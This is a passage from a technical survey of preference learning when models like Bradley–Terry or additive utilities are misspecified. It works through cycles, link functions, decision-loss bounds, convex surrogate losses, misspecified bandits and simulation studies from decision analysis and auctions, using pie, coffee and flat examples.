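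Pukdee and colleagues also find that the Bradley–Terry model can fit exactly if, for any given prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are statistically independent. This would hold if a developer took every preferred response from one language model and every rejected response from another, without matching them. The score of a response is then ln(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are its probabilities under the two sources. This score measures how easy it is to tell the sources apart, so if the better source also uses more bullet points, bullet points will raise the score. When annotators instead write the preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two are strongly dependent. Pukdee and colleagues regard this as a warning that the model may not fit, though dependent responses can still have choice probabilities that satisfy it.

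When each item has its own score, the best-fitting model predicts exactly as many wins for each item as it really has. Violations that leave these totals unchanged therefore leave the scores unchanged. Pukdee and colleagues used this fact in a simulation with 16 items. They started with choice probabilities that satisfied the model and added cycles that cancelled out in every item's total. With 131,072 triplets, the learned scores were close to the same target with the cycles (a root-mean-square error of 0.07) and without them (0.10). But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points with the cycles, compared with 2.8 without. This confirms the theorem, but the violation was designed not to affect the scores.

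Cycles do more harm when some pairs are compared more often than others. In the earlier cycle, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a with probability 0.6, the fitted scores were equal because every pair had the same weight. If the analyst asks about a and b ten times as often as about each other pair, the model ranks a first, c second and b last. If b and c are the frequent pair, the ranking is b, a, c. The ranking then depends on which pair the analyst asked about most, so it can't be used to infer which option the person likes best.

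With limited data, two further quantities affect how well the learner ranks new pairs. The margin is the difference between two options' target scores, and estimation error is less likely to reverse their order when the margin is larger. Connectivity measures how well the training questions constrain the scores of the options the model will later judge. It is the smallest value, over all pairs of functions in the assumed class, of a ratio. The numerator is the mean squared disagreement between the two functions' score differences on the training questions, and the denominator is the variance of the gap between their scores on the later options. Connectivity is zero if two functions can agree on every training question and still rank later options differently. In the pie example, this happens when every question compares two pies that both come with ice cream, because the answers then don't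 constrain the weight on ice cream.

Pukdee and colleagues prove an error bound for the case in which people choose according to Bradley–Terry scores that lie outside the learner's class, as when values have interactions but the learner is additive. Two terms in the bound remain however much data the learner has. The first is the squared gap between the projection and the truth on the later pairs. The second is (ε/c)² divided by connectivity, where ε is the root-mean-square gap in choice probabilities on the training questions and c depends on the range of the scores. A violation that looks small in training can therefore have a much larger effect on poorly connected options. However, the bound is very loose. If scores run from −3 to 3, c is about 0.0025, so ε² is multiplied by more than 160,000.

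Pukdee and colleagues tested whether connectivity matters in practice by training linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and evaluating them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and responses.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
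| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat the two safety data sets, which fits the theory. Four data sets are not much evidence, though, and the one that did best came from the same source as the test. The test labels came from another reward model, which gives every response a single score, so the test could not contain any cycles.

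### Fixing the target in advance

If the fitted scores depend on the questions, one remedy is to define the desired quantity first and then estimate it from the available questions. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani et al., 2026) does this for leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. It defines each language model's score as a function of the true choice probabilities, so the score is defined whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds.

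One of their definitions projects the log-odds for each prompt onto score differences, as HodgeRank does but with equal weights for all pairs, then averages the scores over prompts. This gives the usual scores when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The scores are still well defined when it doesn't, and they don't depend on how often users compared each pair. In the cycle above, all three options get the same score however often each pair is compared.

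Frauen and colleagues first estimate the choice probabilities with any machine-learning method, then correct the bias caused by errors in those estimates. The correction also gives valid confidence intervals. Their method requires every pair to have some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt. It also requires that, for a given prompt, whether people compare a pair does not depend on which option they would prefer. The scores still depend on the mix of prompts, so a leaderboard based on programming questions can differ from one based on poetry.

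The same idea works for the diner. An analyst can decide that the weight on custard should describe a population in which half the pies have ice cream. That weight is then 0.25 whatever mix of pies the café serves, as long as it sometimes serves each kind.

A fixed target keeps the result from depending on which questions happened to be asked, but someone still has to choose the target. Frauen and colleagues also allow the Borda score, which is an option's average probability of beating the others. Suppose a beats b 99% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and c beats a 60% of the time. The log-odds projection ranks a first because of its near-certain win over b. The Borda score ranks c first, with an average of 75% against 69.5% for a. The two rankings would always agree under a correct Bradley–Terry model, but when the model is false, we can't tell from the data which ranking is right.

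### Accurate predictions and unknown weights

In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) show that a model can predict a person's new choices well without having learned the person's values, even when its assumptions are true. They consider people whose values are a weighted sum of m attributes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If answers contain no noise, a number of random comparisons roughly proportional to m/ε is enough to predict all but a share ε of new comparisons from the same source.

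The weights may still be completely unknown. Suppose every question offers a tenant one flat that is both larger and cheaper than the other. The tenant always picks that flat, and a learner that knows this predicts every answer. But a tenant who cares only about size and one who cares only about rent would both give these answers, so any weights the learner reports must be far from the truth for at least one of them. This becomes a problem when someone uses the model to choose between a large, expensive flat and a small, cheap one.

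Ge and colleagues then let the learner choose its questions. With two attributes, it can offer a tenant two flats that would be equally appealing if the tenant weighted both attributes equally. The answer shows which attribute matters more and halves the range of possible weights, so ten questions narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. With m attributes, on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions determine the weights to within ε. The proof assumes that the learner can construct an option with any combination of attributes it needs, which is easier for hypothetical flats than for essays.

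This search needs many more answers when they are noisy, because the most informative questions are those the person finds hardest. Ge and colleagues repeat each question and take the majority answer. With ten attributes, Bradley–Terry noise and values that range from 0 to 1, they would have to repeat a question on the order of 14,000 times, ignoring constant factors, to reach an accuracy of 0.1.

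If a person's preferences do not fit a weighted sum, the choice of questions also determines which weighted-sum approximation the learner recovers. The algorithm of Ge and colleagues compares every new option with the same baseline. If attributes interact in the person's preferences, the algorithm would presumably learn the trade-offs that hold near that baseline and apply them everywhere.

Noise can also help the learner. If the tenant's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, even a choice between one flat and another that is both larger and cheaper is informative, because the tenant picks the worse flat more often when the difference in value is small. The learner can therefore estimate that difference from the frequency of errors, and can identify the weights from enough varied questions. Ge and colleagues point out that this information comes from the assumed form of the noise. If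 that form is wrong, a learner that relies on it will get the weights wrong.

### The wrong link function

The link function turns a difference in value into a choice probability. In the Bradley–Terry model it is the logistic function σ. Replacing σ with the normal CDF changes little, as the earlier comparison showed, but other departures from σ matter more.

Suppose a person follows the Bradley–Terry formula on 80% of questions and answers the rest at random. They then choose the better option with probability 0.1 + 0.8σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference in value. This probability never exceeds 90%. Suppose four options have the values z = 0, m = 2, a = 4 and b = 5, and the analyst compares m with z, a with m, and b with z.

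| Comparison | True difference | Choice probability | Difference in fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| m over z | 2 | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| a over m | 2 | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| b over z | 5 | 89.5% | 2.14 |

The fitted score of a is 1.42 + 1.42 = 2.83 (summed before rounding), which puts a above b, although the person prefers b. The model reproduces all three choice frequencies exactly, so the data contain no evidence of the mistake. The error arises because random answers compress large differences more than small ones, and the learner measured b with one large difference and a with two small ones.

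Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proposes a way to learn without knowing the link. He assumes only that the probability of preferring one response to another is some increasing function of the difference in their rewards. His aim is to find the best policy, which for a language model is the probability of each response to a prompt, subject to a limit on how far it may move from a reference model. When KL divergence measures this movement, the best policy is

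π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where r is the reward, π_ref the reference model and β a constant that depends on the limit. For any two responses to the same prompt, the difference in ln(π\*/π_ref) is therefore the difference in reward divided by β. Statisticians call the result a single-index model, because everything that affects the choice enters through this one number. The link function remains unspecified and absorbs β.

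Kallus develops three learners on this basis. For each candidate policy, the first finds the increasing link that makes the recorded answers most probable, then selects the policy with the highest likelihood. Finding the link is an isotonic regression, like the one for the coffee drinker. Because this likelihood can be rough and hard to optimise, the second learner estimates the link by smoothing the answers. The third treats the problem as ranking and needs no link. Kallus proves that the first learner converges to the best policy as the data grow, but his theorem gives no rate. He describes his experiments on synthetic data and the Qwen3 language model as a proof of concept.

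The choice of questions matters more when the link is unknown. The three comparisons in the table can't determine whether a or b is better, because the analyst can't tell whether one large step exceeds two small ones without knowing the link. Kallus's identification condition requires triples of responses in which people compare all three pairs. The two smaller differences in each triple must add up to the largest, which, with enough variety, fixes the scale of differences up to a constant factor. In the example, the analyst could also ask about a and z. The person would choose a over z 88.6% of the time and b over z 89.5% of the time, so b must be better under any increasing link. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take nearly 10,000 answers to each question.

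The method removes one assumption but still requires that the same link apply to every prompt and pair, that each response have a single reward, and that the best policy belong to the class the learner searches. No link can represent a person with cyclic preferences.

### Response monotonicity

So far, the learner has had unlimited data or a large sample. Response monotonicity is about what happens when one more answer arrives. Bareilles and colleagues derive their weaker guarantee, which covers only the gap between the two scores, from a formula for the effect of that answer. If it has a small weight, the gap changes by approximately that weight times a positive number times

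gᵀH⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the score gap with respect to the model's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a strict minimum where H is positive definite, this quantity is positive unless g is zero. The result covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It doesn't cover loss functions that pull every gap towards a fixed size, because these can shrink a gap that is already larger. For linear scores with a strongly convex penalty, the guarantee extends to any number of added comparisons.

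Whether each score also moves in the right direction depends on the gradients of the two scores. A small gradient step raises the preferred option's score if the gradient of that score has a larger inner product with itself than with the gradient of the rejected option's score. The earlier example, with attributes (1, 0) for the preferred option and (2, 0) for the rejected one, fails this condition because the products are 1 and 2. The condition can easily fail for language models too, because two responses that differ by a few words may well have similar gradients.

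In experiments with Llama models, Bareilles and colleagues also saw the scores of rejected responses rise. The base models did somewhat better than the instruction-tuned ones, though not consistently. When a language model's probabilities for both responses in a pair fall, the lost probability must go to other responses, including some that no annotator has judged.

Fageot and colleagues look for models that keep the individual guarantee and can still generalise. They prove that linear scores have response monotonicity when the attributes form a "diffusion embedding", a term based on an analogy with heat. A comparison moves heat from the rejected option to the preferred one, and the heat then spreads to similar options, but the preferred option still ends up warmer than before. In the simplest case, the options fall into categories, such as videos grouped by channel, and each video's score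 is its channel's score plus an individual term. A comparison between two videos from the same channel changes only their individual terms. If the channels differ, the score of the preferred video's channel also rises and that of the other channel falls.

Numerical attributes often lack this structure. When Fageot and colleagues generated random attributes for up to 15 options, response monotonicity was likely with many attributes per option and rare with many options per attribute. Giving each option its own term made monotonicity much more common. In simulations, models with suitable attributes needed fewer comparisons than a model with only a separate score for each option, but the simulated values had exactly the structure that the models with attributes assumed.

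A learner can satisfy response monotonicity and still infer something false from a truthful answer. Suppose the diner reports preferring pie with ice cream to pie with both ice cream and custard. An additive learner attributes the difference to custard and lowers its weight. This lowers the score of the rejected pie and leaves the score of the preferred pie unchanged, as response monotonicity allows. But it also lowers the score of pie with custard alone, which the diner likes as much as pie with ice cream alone.

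## Does a small violation guarantee a small loss?

An additive model misjudges the diner's taste for custard, but this may not matter to someone who only wants help ordering one pie. The relevant error is then the decision loss, which is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option the learned model ranks first. A model can be wrong about most options and still have a decision loss of zero if it ranks the best option first.

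### The 2ε bound

Suppose the learned function f is within ε of the true value function v on every option. Let a be the option with the highest f and a\* the option with the highest v. Then

v(a) ≥ f(a) − ε ≥ f(a\*) − ε ≥ v(a\*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the closeness of f to v, and the middle step holds because f ranks a first, so the decision loss is at most 2ε. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses the same fact for bandit problems, where a learner tries options one at a time and observes a reward for each. The factor of 2 cannot be smaller in general, because f may overrate a by ε and underrate a\* by ε.

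The bound holds for any menu drawn from the options, and for lotteries too, since an average of gaps of at most ε is also at most ε. If the best option beats all others by more than 2ε, f ranks it first and the loss is zero. If ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2, so under the Bradley–Terry model the person would choose the best option over f's pick no more than about 55% of the time.

The bound requires the function the learner returns to be close to v on every option, which a small average distance does not ensure. A small violation distance means only that some function in the assumed class is close to v, and the learner may return a different one. If the violation distance is ε in the largest-gap norm and the learner returns a function within η of a nearest function in the class, the bound becomes 2(ε + η), and nothing so far limits η.

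### The loss curve for two toppings

The pie example meets both requirements when the learner fits an additive function by least squares and weights the four pies equally. For v = x₁ + x₂ + γx₁x₂, this fit is also a nearest additive function under the largest-gap norm, at a distance of ε = |γ|/4.

When γ is negative, the fitted function changes by 1 − |γ|/2 with each added topping. Until |γ| reaches 2, it ranks the pie with both toppings first. That pie is really worth 2 − |γ|, and a pie with one topping is worth 1, so the choice costs nothing up to |γ| = 1 and |γ| − 1 after that. Beyond |γ| = 2 the fitted function ranks the plain pie first. The plain pie is worth 0, so the loss is 1. In terms of the violation distance,

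loss = 0 for ε ≤ 0.25, 4ε − 1 for ε between 0.25 and 0.5, and 1 for larger ε.

| γ | Violation distance ε | Bound 2ε | Pie the model ranks first | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | both toppings | 0 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | both toppings | 0 |
| −1.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | both toppings | 0.5 |
| −1.9 | 0.475 | 0.95 | both toppings | 0.9 |
| −3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | plain | 1 |
| −4 | 1 | 2 | plain | 1 |

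The bound is conservative for small violations. It guarantees the correct choice only while the pie with both toppings leads by more than 2ε, which requires ε below 1/6, but the model chooses correctly up to 0.25. As ε approaches 0.5, the loss approaches the full 2ε.

At ε = 0.25, the share of misranked pairs jumps to one third, but the loss doesn't jump, because the pies that change places in the diner's ranking are equally good at that point. At ε = 0.5, the recommendation switches from the richest pie to the plainest, and the loss is again continuous because both pies are worth 0. The same system therefore fails abruptly when measured by ranking errors but gradually when measured by decision loss.

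The loss may not change continuously with ε, though. If the café offers only custard pie and pie with both toppings, the loss still climbs from 0 to 1 as ε goes from 0.25 to 0.5. It then drops abruptly to 0, because the fitted function now ranks the pie with fewer toppings first, as the diner does. When the top two options change places in the learned ranking, the loss can jump by as much as 2ε in either direction, and a larger violation can remove a loss that a smaller one caused.

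### Small on average, large where it matters

Suppose that ice cream and custard together make the diner ill. Let γ = −10, so the pie with both toppings is worth −8. One order in 10,000 is for that pie, and the rest are split equally among the other three kinds. An additive function fitted to these orders has a root-mean-square gap of only 0.1, but it assigns 1.99 to the pie with both toppings and ranks it first. A diner who follows that ranking loses 9, which is 90 times the root-mean-square gap.

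A root-mean-square gap of r allows a gap of up to r/√w on an option that makes up a share w of the data. If the learned model picks a and the best option is a\*, the loss can therefore be as large as

r · √(1/w(a) + 1/w(a\*)).

In the café this is about 10, close to the actual loss. If 10,000 options are equally common, the formula allows a loss of 141 times r. The average gap is useful only if the chosen option is reasonably common in the data, and the option with the highest learned score often isn't.

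The café example also fails the second requirement. The violation distance in the largest-gap norm is 2.5, so choosing with a nearest additive function would lead to a loss of at most 5. The equal-weight fit is such a function, and choosing with it gives the diner plain pie, a loss of 1. But the learner gets a different additive function from the café's orders, one that fits the common pies almost perfectly.

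Lattimore and colleagues contrast guarantees on the mean squared error with guarantees on the largest error. If a learner fits a linear function of d features to n random options, and some linear function is within ε of the truth everywhere, the mean squared error on new options from the same source is of order d/n + ε², so the number of features does not multiply ε. The largest error over all options can be much larger, and the 2ε bound depends on that error.

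### When the logistic loss finds the wrong function

A developer may care about predicting which of two options a person will choose, not about the exact size of the difference. Finding the linear function that gets the most comparisons right is computationally intractable in general. Minimising a convex loss, such as the logistic loss of Bradley–Terry training, is much easier, so developers do that instead. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) proves that for any convex loss and any error rate ν above zero, there are data on which some linear classifier has an error rate of ν, but the classifier that minimises the loss has an error rate of 1 or arbitrarily close to it.

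The result applies to preferences because learning a weighted sum from comparisons is a classification problem, as Ge and colleagues point out. Each comparison becomes a point whose coordinates are the differences between the two options' attributes, and the option chosen determines the point's class. The construction of Ben-David and colleagues can then be restated as a question about sugar.

Suppose a coffee drinker prefers one spoonful to none, and none to ten. The learner assumes that the value of a coffee is w times the number of spoonfuls. Nine tenths of the questions compare none with one, the rest compare none with ten, and the answers contain no noise. Any positive w predicts 90% of them correctly. But the slope of the average logistic loss at w = 0 is

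½ · (0.1 · 10 − 0.9 · 1) = 0.05.

A positive slope means that the loss falls as w becomes negative. The loss is lowest at about w = −0.018, where the model predicts that the drinker will always choose the coffee without sugar. That prediction is wrong 90% of the time. The ten-spoonful questions are rarer, but each produces ten times the difference in score, so they influence w more. If they used eight spoonfuls instead, w would be positive. As the larger amount passes nine, the fitted w moves smoothly through zero while the accuracy drops from 90% to 10%.

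However, a less accurate model can lead to a better decision. If the drinker can have none, one or ten spoonfuls, the model with 90% accuracy recommends ten, which the drinker likes least, while the model with 10% accuracy recommends none, the drinker's second choice.

This failure requires misspecification. The logistic loss is "classification calibrated", meaning that if the learner can represent any function, minimising the loss also minimises the error rate. With linear classifiers, the same is true if one of them gets every comparison right. The error rate in Ben-David and colleagues' worst case therefore jumps from 0 at ν = 0 to 1 at any positive ν. But the smaller ν is, the more extreme the exceptions must be. In the coffee example, if 1% of comparisons are exceptions, their differences must be more than 99 times as large as the ordinary ones to reverse the sign of w.

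Limiting this ratio removes the jump. Scale the attributes so that no difference between two options is longer than 1, and suppose that some linear classifier is right by a margin of at least M on all but a share ν of the comparisons. (The margin is the distance of a point from the boundary between the two predictions.) Ben-David and colleagues prove that minimising the hinge loss, which is zero for answers predicted with enough margin and rises linearly below that, gives an error rate below

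(1 + 1/M) · ν.

With a margin M of 0.1 and 1% exceptions, the error rate is below 11%. No convex loss can guarantee an error rate below half this bound, up to a cap of 50%. For small margins, the lower bound for the logistic loss grows at a similar rate, in proportion to 1/M, while the lower bound for the exponential loss grows exponentially until it reaches its cap.

The spread of the data can help even more. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) assumes that a linear classifier separates the uncorrupted data with a margin of at least order 1/√d, where d is the number of attributes, and that each class is spread about evenly in all directions, with a single peak and light tails. Minimising a convex loss then gives a negligible error rate on the uncorrupted data, even if an adversary mislabels a constant fraction of the examples. The sugar questions don't meet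 the second assumption, because a tenth of them lie ten times further out than the rest. Another remedy is to control the number of errors more directly, as the agnostic learner for monotone functions described earlier does, but this can take exponential time.

### How the number of features amplifies the error

Least squares can go wrong even if every option has equal weight and the learner has unlimited data. Suppose a software subscription has 101 optional add-ons at $7 each. A customer has no use for any of them, but the seller pays a $100 rebate to anyone who takes at least 51. The customer's best plan still has no add-ons. An additive function that starts at $50 and subtracts $7 per add-on is within $50 of the true value of every plan, and it ranks the best plan first.

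The least-squares fit over all 2¹⁰¹ plans is a different additive function. In a random plan, one more add-on triggers the rebate 7.96% of the time, so it adds $7.96 in rebate on average and costs $7. Each add-on therefore has a fitted value of +$0.96, and the plan with the highest fitted value takes all 101. That plan is actually the worst possible, with a net cost of $607. A violation of at most $50, about 8% of the range of values, produces a loss equal to the whole range.

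A bound on this amplification follows from the least-squares formula. Describe each option by a vector of d features and suppose the true values are within ε of some linear function of them. Let e(a) be the gap on option a, ρ(a) the share of queries about a, and G the sum of ρ(a)aaᵀ over all options. The gaps shift the fitted value of an option b by

Σ ρ(a) · e(a) · bᵀG⁻¹a ≤ ε · √(bᵀG⁻¹b).

The number bᵀG⁻¹b is large if b differs from the queried options in directions the queries hardly cover. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the best choice of queries reduces the largest value of bᵀG⁻¹b over all options to exactly d. Every fitted value is then within ε(1 + √d) of the truth, so by the 2ε bound the loss is at most 2ε(1 + √d). Weighting all combinations of yes/no attributes equally is one such choice. For the subscription, d is 102 (one feature per add-on and a constant), so with these queries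 the loss could not have exceeded $1,110.

Lattimore and colleagues show that the learner can get nearly the same guarantee from about 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen queries, where d is the number of features. These keep the loss to at most about 2ε(1 + √(2d)), however many options there are. With ten features, this means about 50 queries and a loss of at most about 10.9ε.

A poor choice of queries can cause a larger error. If the analyst asks the first diner (γ = −1.5) about every pie except the one with both toppings, an additive function fits the three answers exactly and predicts 2 for the fourth pie. The true value is 0.5, so the error is 1.5, four times the violation distance of 0.375. For a given set of features and number of queries, Lattimore and colleagues define λ as the largest value a linear function can reach on any option while staying between −1 and 1 on the queried ones, when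 the queries are chosen to make that value as small as possible. They prove that this many queries cannot guarantee an error below ε(1 + λ), but can guarantee any error larger than ε(1 + 2λ). With three queries among the four pies, λ is 3, so the limits are 4ε and 7ε.

A better algorithm cannot always avoid the factor √d. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du and colleagues, 2019) introduced the argument, which Lattimore and colleagues adapt to bandits. A space with enough dimensions contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular unit vectors, where the inner product of any two different vectors is between −ε and ε. Each vector serves as the features of one option, and one option is worth 1 while all the others are worth 0. The linear function whose weights are the features of the option worth 1 gives that option a value of 1 and every other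 option a value between −ε and ε. The violation distance is therefore at most ε, but every query returns 0 until the learner happens to choose the option worth 1.

With ε = 0.1 and a million options, about 11,000 features are enough for this construction, and the search takes 500,000 queries on average. The linear function that identifies the best option is in the class the whole time. More generally, with d features there are cases in which finding an option within δ of the best takes at least

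½ · exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²)

queries. For 1,000 features, that is 18 trillion queries for δ = 2ε and about 530,000 for δ = 3ε, but only 74 for δ = 5ε. The trade-off is so steep that a slightly more modest target can turn an impossible search into an easy one. The geometry is not exotic, since random directions are often nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. But a person who values one option in a million and is indifferent between all the rest would be unusual.

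Noise and repetition don't change the basic result. If the learner chooses among k options for T rounds and sees a noisy reward each time, Lattimore and colleagues bound its total loss by a constant times

√(dT log(kT)) + εT√d log T.

The first term becomes negligible per round as T grows, but the second doesn't, so the bound doesn't guarantee that more rounds will remove the effect of the violation.

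Du and colleagues prove that problems involving a series of decisions have "hard thresholds" for how good the approximation must be. Even if linear functions approximate the rewards and the effects of actions to within order √(H/d), where H is the number of steps, a learner may need exponentially many trials. They note that supervised learning doesn't have this problem when the data distribution is fixed. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) cites the matching positive result that, with a simulator, a number of samples polynomial in d/ε is enough to find a policy within order ε√d of the best.

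### A claimed jump in the number of comparisons

Results about how many answers a learner needs can also look more abrupt than results about loss. Ge and colleagues prove that under Bradley–Terry noise, a learner may need exponentially many answers to predict which option is better, even if its model is correct. In the proof, every question concerns the same nearly tied pair, so each answer is almost a coin flip. Choosing the wrong option from such a pair would cause very little loss.

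Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, claims that misspecification itself causes a jump in the number of comparisons needed to learn a ranking. Let n be the number of items and Δ the smallest difference between two items' scores. Here, γ is the largest gap between a true choice probability and the prediction of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. According to Guo, learning the ranking takes on the order of n log n/Δ² comparisons if γ = 0, but at least on the order of n²/γ² if the model is even slightly wrong. The main text places the jump at any γ above zero, but the appendix places it at γ = Δ/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

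For 500 items with Δ = 0.008, the threshold is 0.000016. Guo takes values of γ between 0.06 and 0.14 from studies of disagreement between annotators, which would put nearly all real preference data in the regime that requires many more comparisons. In Guo's simulations, raising γ from 0 to 0.01 increased the number of comparisons from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 items, and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500 items.

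The proof does not support the claim. The appendix derives a minimum of log n/(4γ²) comparisons, then equates it with order n²/γ² on the grounds that Δ = 1/n. But Δ does not appear in the derived minimum, so no value of Δ can turn log n into n². For 500 items and γ = 0.1, the derived minimum is 155 comparisons and the claimed minimum, ignoring constants, is 25 million.

The proof sketch in the main text instead relies on the claim that, under misspecification, only the comparisons that include one of two neighbouring items help to order them, about 4/n of the total. The same is true when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, because the other comparisons don't depend on these two items' scores. Completing the calculation with the sketch's own expressions gives a minimum proportional to n²γ²/Δ², which rises smoothly from zero, with no jump, as γ increases.

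The claimed rate also changes in the wrong direction. As γ rises from 0.01 to 0.1, n²/γ² falls by a factor of 100, but making one pair's choice probability fit the model worse should not make the other items easier to rank.

A jump at Δ/n is impossible if the scores stay within a fixed range. For 100 items with Δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0005. If the choice probabilities depart from the Bradley–Terry model by that much, fewer than one of 1,847 answers will change on average. For N answers, the KL divergence between the data with and without the violation is at most of order Nγ². With N = n log n/Δ² and γ = Δ/n, this is (log n)/n, which goes to zero as n grows, so the two kinds of data are practically indistinguishable when there are many items. A method that finds the ranking at γ = 0 will then also find it at γ = Δ/n with about the same number of answers.

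Guo acknowledges that simulations cannot confirm the discontinuity. They suggest, however, that a violation of one percentage point can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed for ranking. Such an increase is plausible when the violation is larger than Δ/n. A learner that can no longer rely on one score per item may have to estimate each pair separately, and 500 items form 124,750 pairs.

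## What happens in experiments as the violation grows?

The pie and sugar examples each concern one invented person. To measure how much a false assumption usually worsens choices, researchers simulate many decision makers whose preferences a simple model cannot represent exactly, then compare the model's choices with the best ones. They can calculate the loss because, unlike in a study of real people, they know the true values.

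### Omitted and confounded criteria

Stewart (1996) simulated a person choosing from a list of options, none of which beats another on every criterion. The person's true values are additive in an ideal set of criteria, but the analyst builds an additive model from an imperfect set. In some simulations this set omits criteria, and in others it confounds them, so that one measured attribute reflects several. The simulated person may also give inconsistent answers.

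Confounding can create interactions that the true values do not contain. Suppose a tenant values a flat at √quiet + √light, with both rated from 0 to 10, but the analyst records light and a "pleasantness" score, the average of quiet and light. When light is 0, raising pleasantness from 4 to 5 means quiet rises from 8 to 10, which adds 0.33 to the flat's value. When light is 7, the same change means quiet rises from 1 to 3, which adds 0.73. The tenant's values are therefore not additive in the recorded attributes. If the flat's value were linear in quiet and light, this mixing would not create an interaction, because any weighted sum of quiet and light is also a weighted sum of pleasantness and light.

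Stewart found that additive value functions recover the ideal ranking well if the departures are moderate and the analyst models how the value of an improvement changes with the starting level. He singled out a shift in the person's reference point, the level that separates gains from losses, as potentially the most damaging departure. The type of question the analyst asks can cause this shift.

Durbach (2003), in *The treatment of uncertainty in multicriteria decision making*, repeated the exercise for options with uncertain outcomes. Each option's performance depended on which scenario occurred, and the true preferences followed a multiplicative utility function, in which attributes interact. An additive model that used all the scenarios still did very well. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ranking, and the option it ranked first had an average true rank of 1.47.

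Durbach then added four more departures, in which the analyst omitted up to two criteria, mixed criteria to violate independence (at strengths of 0, 0.1 and 0.3), let the reference points shift, or approximated each attribute's curve with only one, two or four straight segments. The table gives rank correlations for the additive model and three cruder versions of it, averaged over all combinations of these settings, including the mildest.

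| Model | Without the four departures | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, all scenarios | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Additive, average outcomes only | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Additive, most likely scenarios only | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Additive, uncertainty ignored | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The full additive model worsened the most but remained the best of the four. The average true rank of its first choice fell from 1.47 to 3.25. Replacing uncertain outcomes with their averages did about as much harm as the four departures together, and far more than ignoring the interactions in the multiplicative function.

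Omitted criteria and violated independence had the most statistically significant effects. The effect of shifting reference points was less consistent, and for some models it was not significant. This differs from Stewart's emphasis, but the studies used different true preferences. Any such comparison also depends on how large the experimenter makes each departure, and there is no common scale for comparing, for example, the omission of two criteria with mixing criteria at a strength of 0.3.

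Ordinary estimation error can be just as harmful. In a separate experiment without the four departures, errors of 0.05 in the criterion weights worsened the average true rank of the additive model's first choice from 1.53 to 1.97, and errors of 0.1 worsened it to 2.90. The second 0.05 of error worsened the rank about twice as much as the first.

The straight segments test a stricter assumption than additivity. A model with one segment per attribute is a weighted sum, so it gives the fortieth square metre of a flat the same value as the tenth. Stewart (1993) had already concluded from a simulation that analysts need to model the curves in people's values. According to Durbach, Stewart's later study also found that a single segment gave extremely poor results. The difference was much smaller in Durbach's own simulations, where the average true rank of the first choice was 3.55 with one segment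 and 2.99 with four. Durbach attributes this to the true curves in these simulations, which happened to lie close to a straight line.

### Sums over small groups of attributes

If additivity is too strict, an analyst can permit some interactions without permitting all of them. A generalised additive independence (GAI) model is a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of attributes, and the groups may overlap. For example, a company buying hard drives might value speed more in a large drive, and care less about the warranty if the drive is fast. Its values could then be

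v = f(capacity, speed) + g(speed, warranty).

Speed interacts with both capacity and warranty, but capacity and warranty do not interact directly. The four-point test for capacity and warranty therefore gives zero whenever speed is held fixed.

This can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If the ten five-level attributes in the earlier example form a chain in which only neighbours interact, the model needs 185 numbers, compared with 761 when every pair can interact.

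The terms are harder to interpret than those of an additive function. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, point out that an analyst can add any function of the shared attribute to one term and subtract it from the other without changing the total. In their example, one version of a term assigns 10 and 5 to two combinations of levels, and an equally valid version assigns them 5 and 10, so the term alone does not show which combination the person prefers. They solve this by asking about one group of attributes at a time, with fixed reference levels for every other attribute that shares a group with any of its members. To learn f, the analyst would ask about capacity and speed for drives with a standard warranty.

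### Auctions with an additive approximation

*Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (Engel and Wellman, 2014) uses these models to measure how much assuming additivity worsens the outcome of an auction. One buyer faces five sellers, each of whom can supply a product in many configurations at different costs. The best outcome is the seller and configuration with the largest surplus, which is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. Efficiency is the surplus the auction achieves as a percentage of this maximum, so the shortfall from 100% is a form of decision loss.

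The buyer's values are random GAI functions. One auction sets prices for combinations of levels within each of the buyer's true groups. The other replaces the buyer's values with an additive approximation and sets a price for each level of each attribute separately. In both, prices fall over many rounds, and in each round the sellers bid on the configurations most profitable for them.

In one experiment, the buyer's values had six groups of attributes, and Engel and Wellman varied the size of the largest group. With one attribute per group, the values are additive and the additive auction performs optimally. As the largest group grew, the additive auction's efficiency fell, while the GAI auction's hardly changed.

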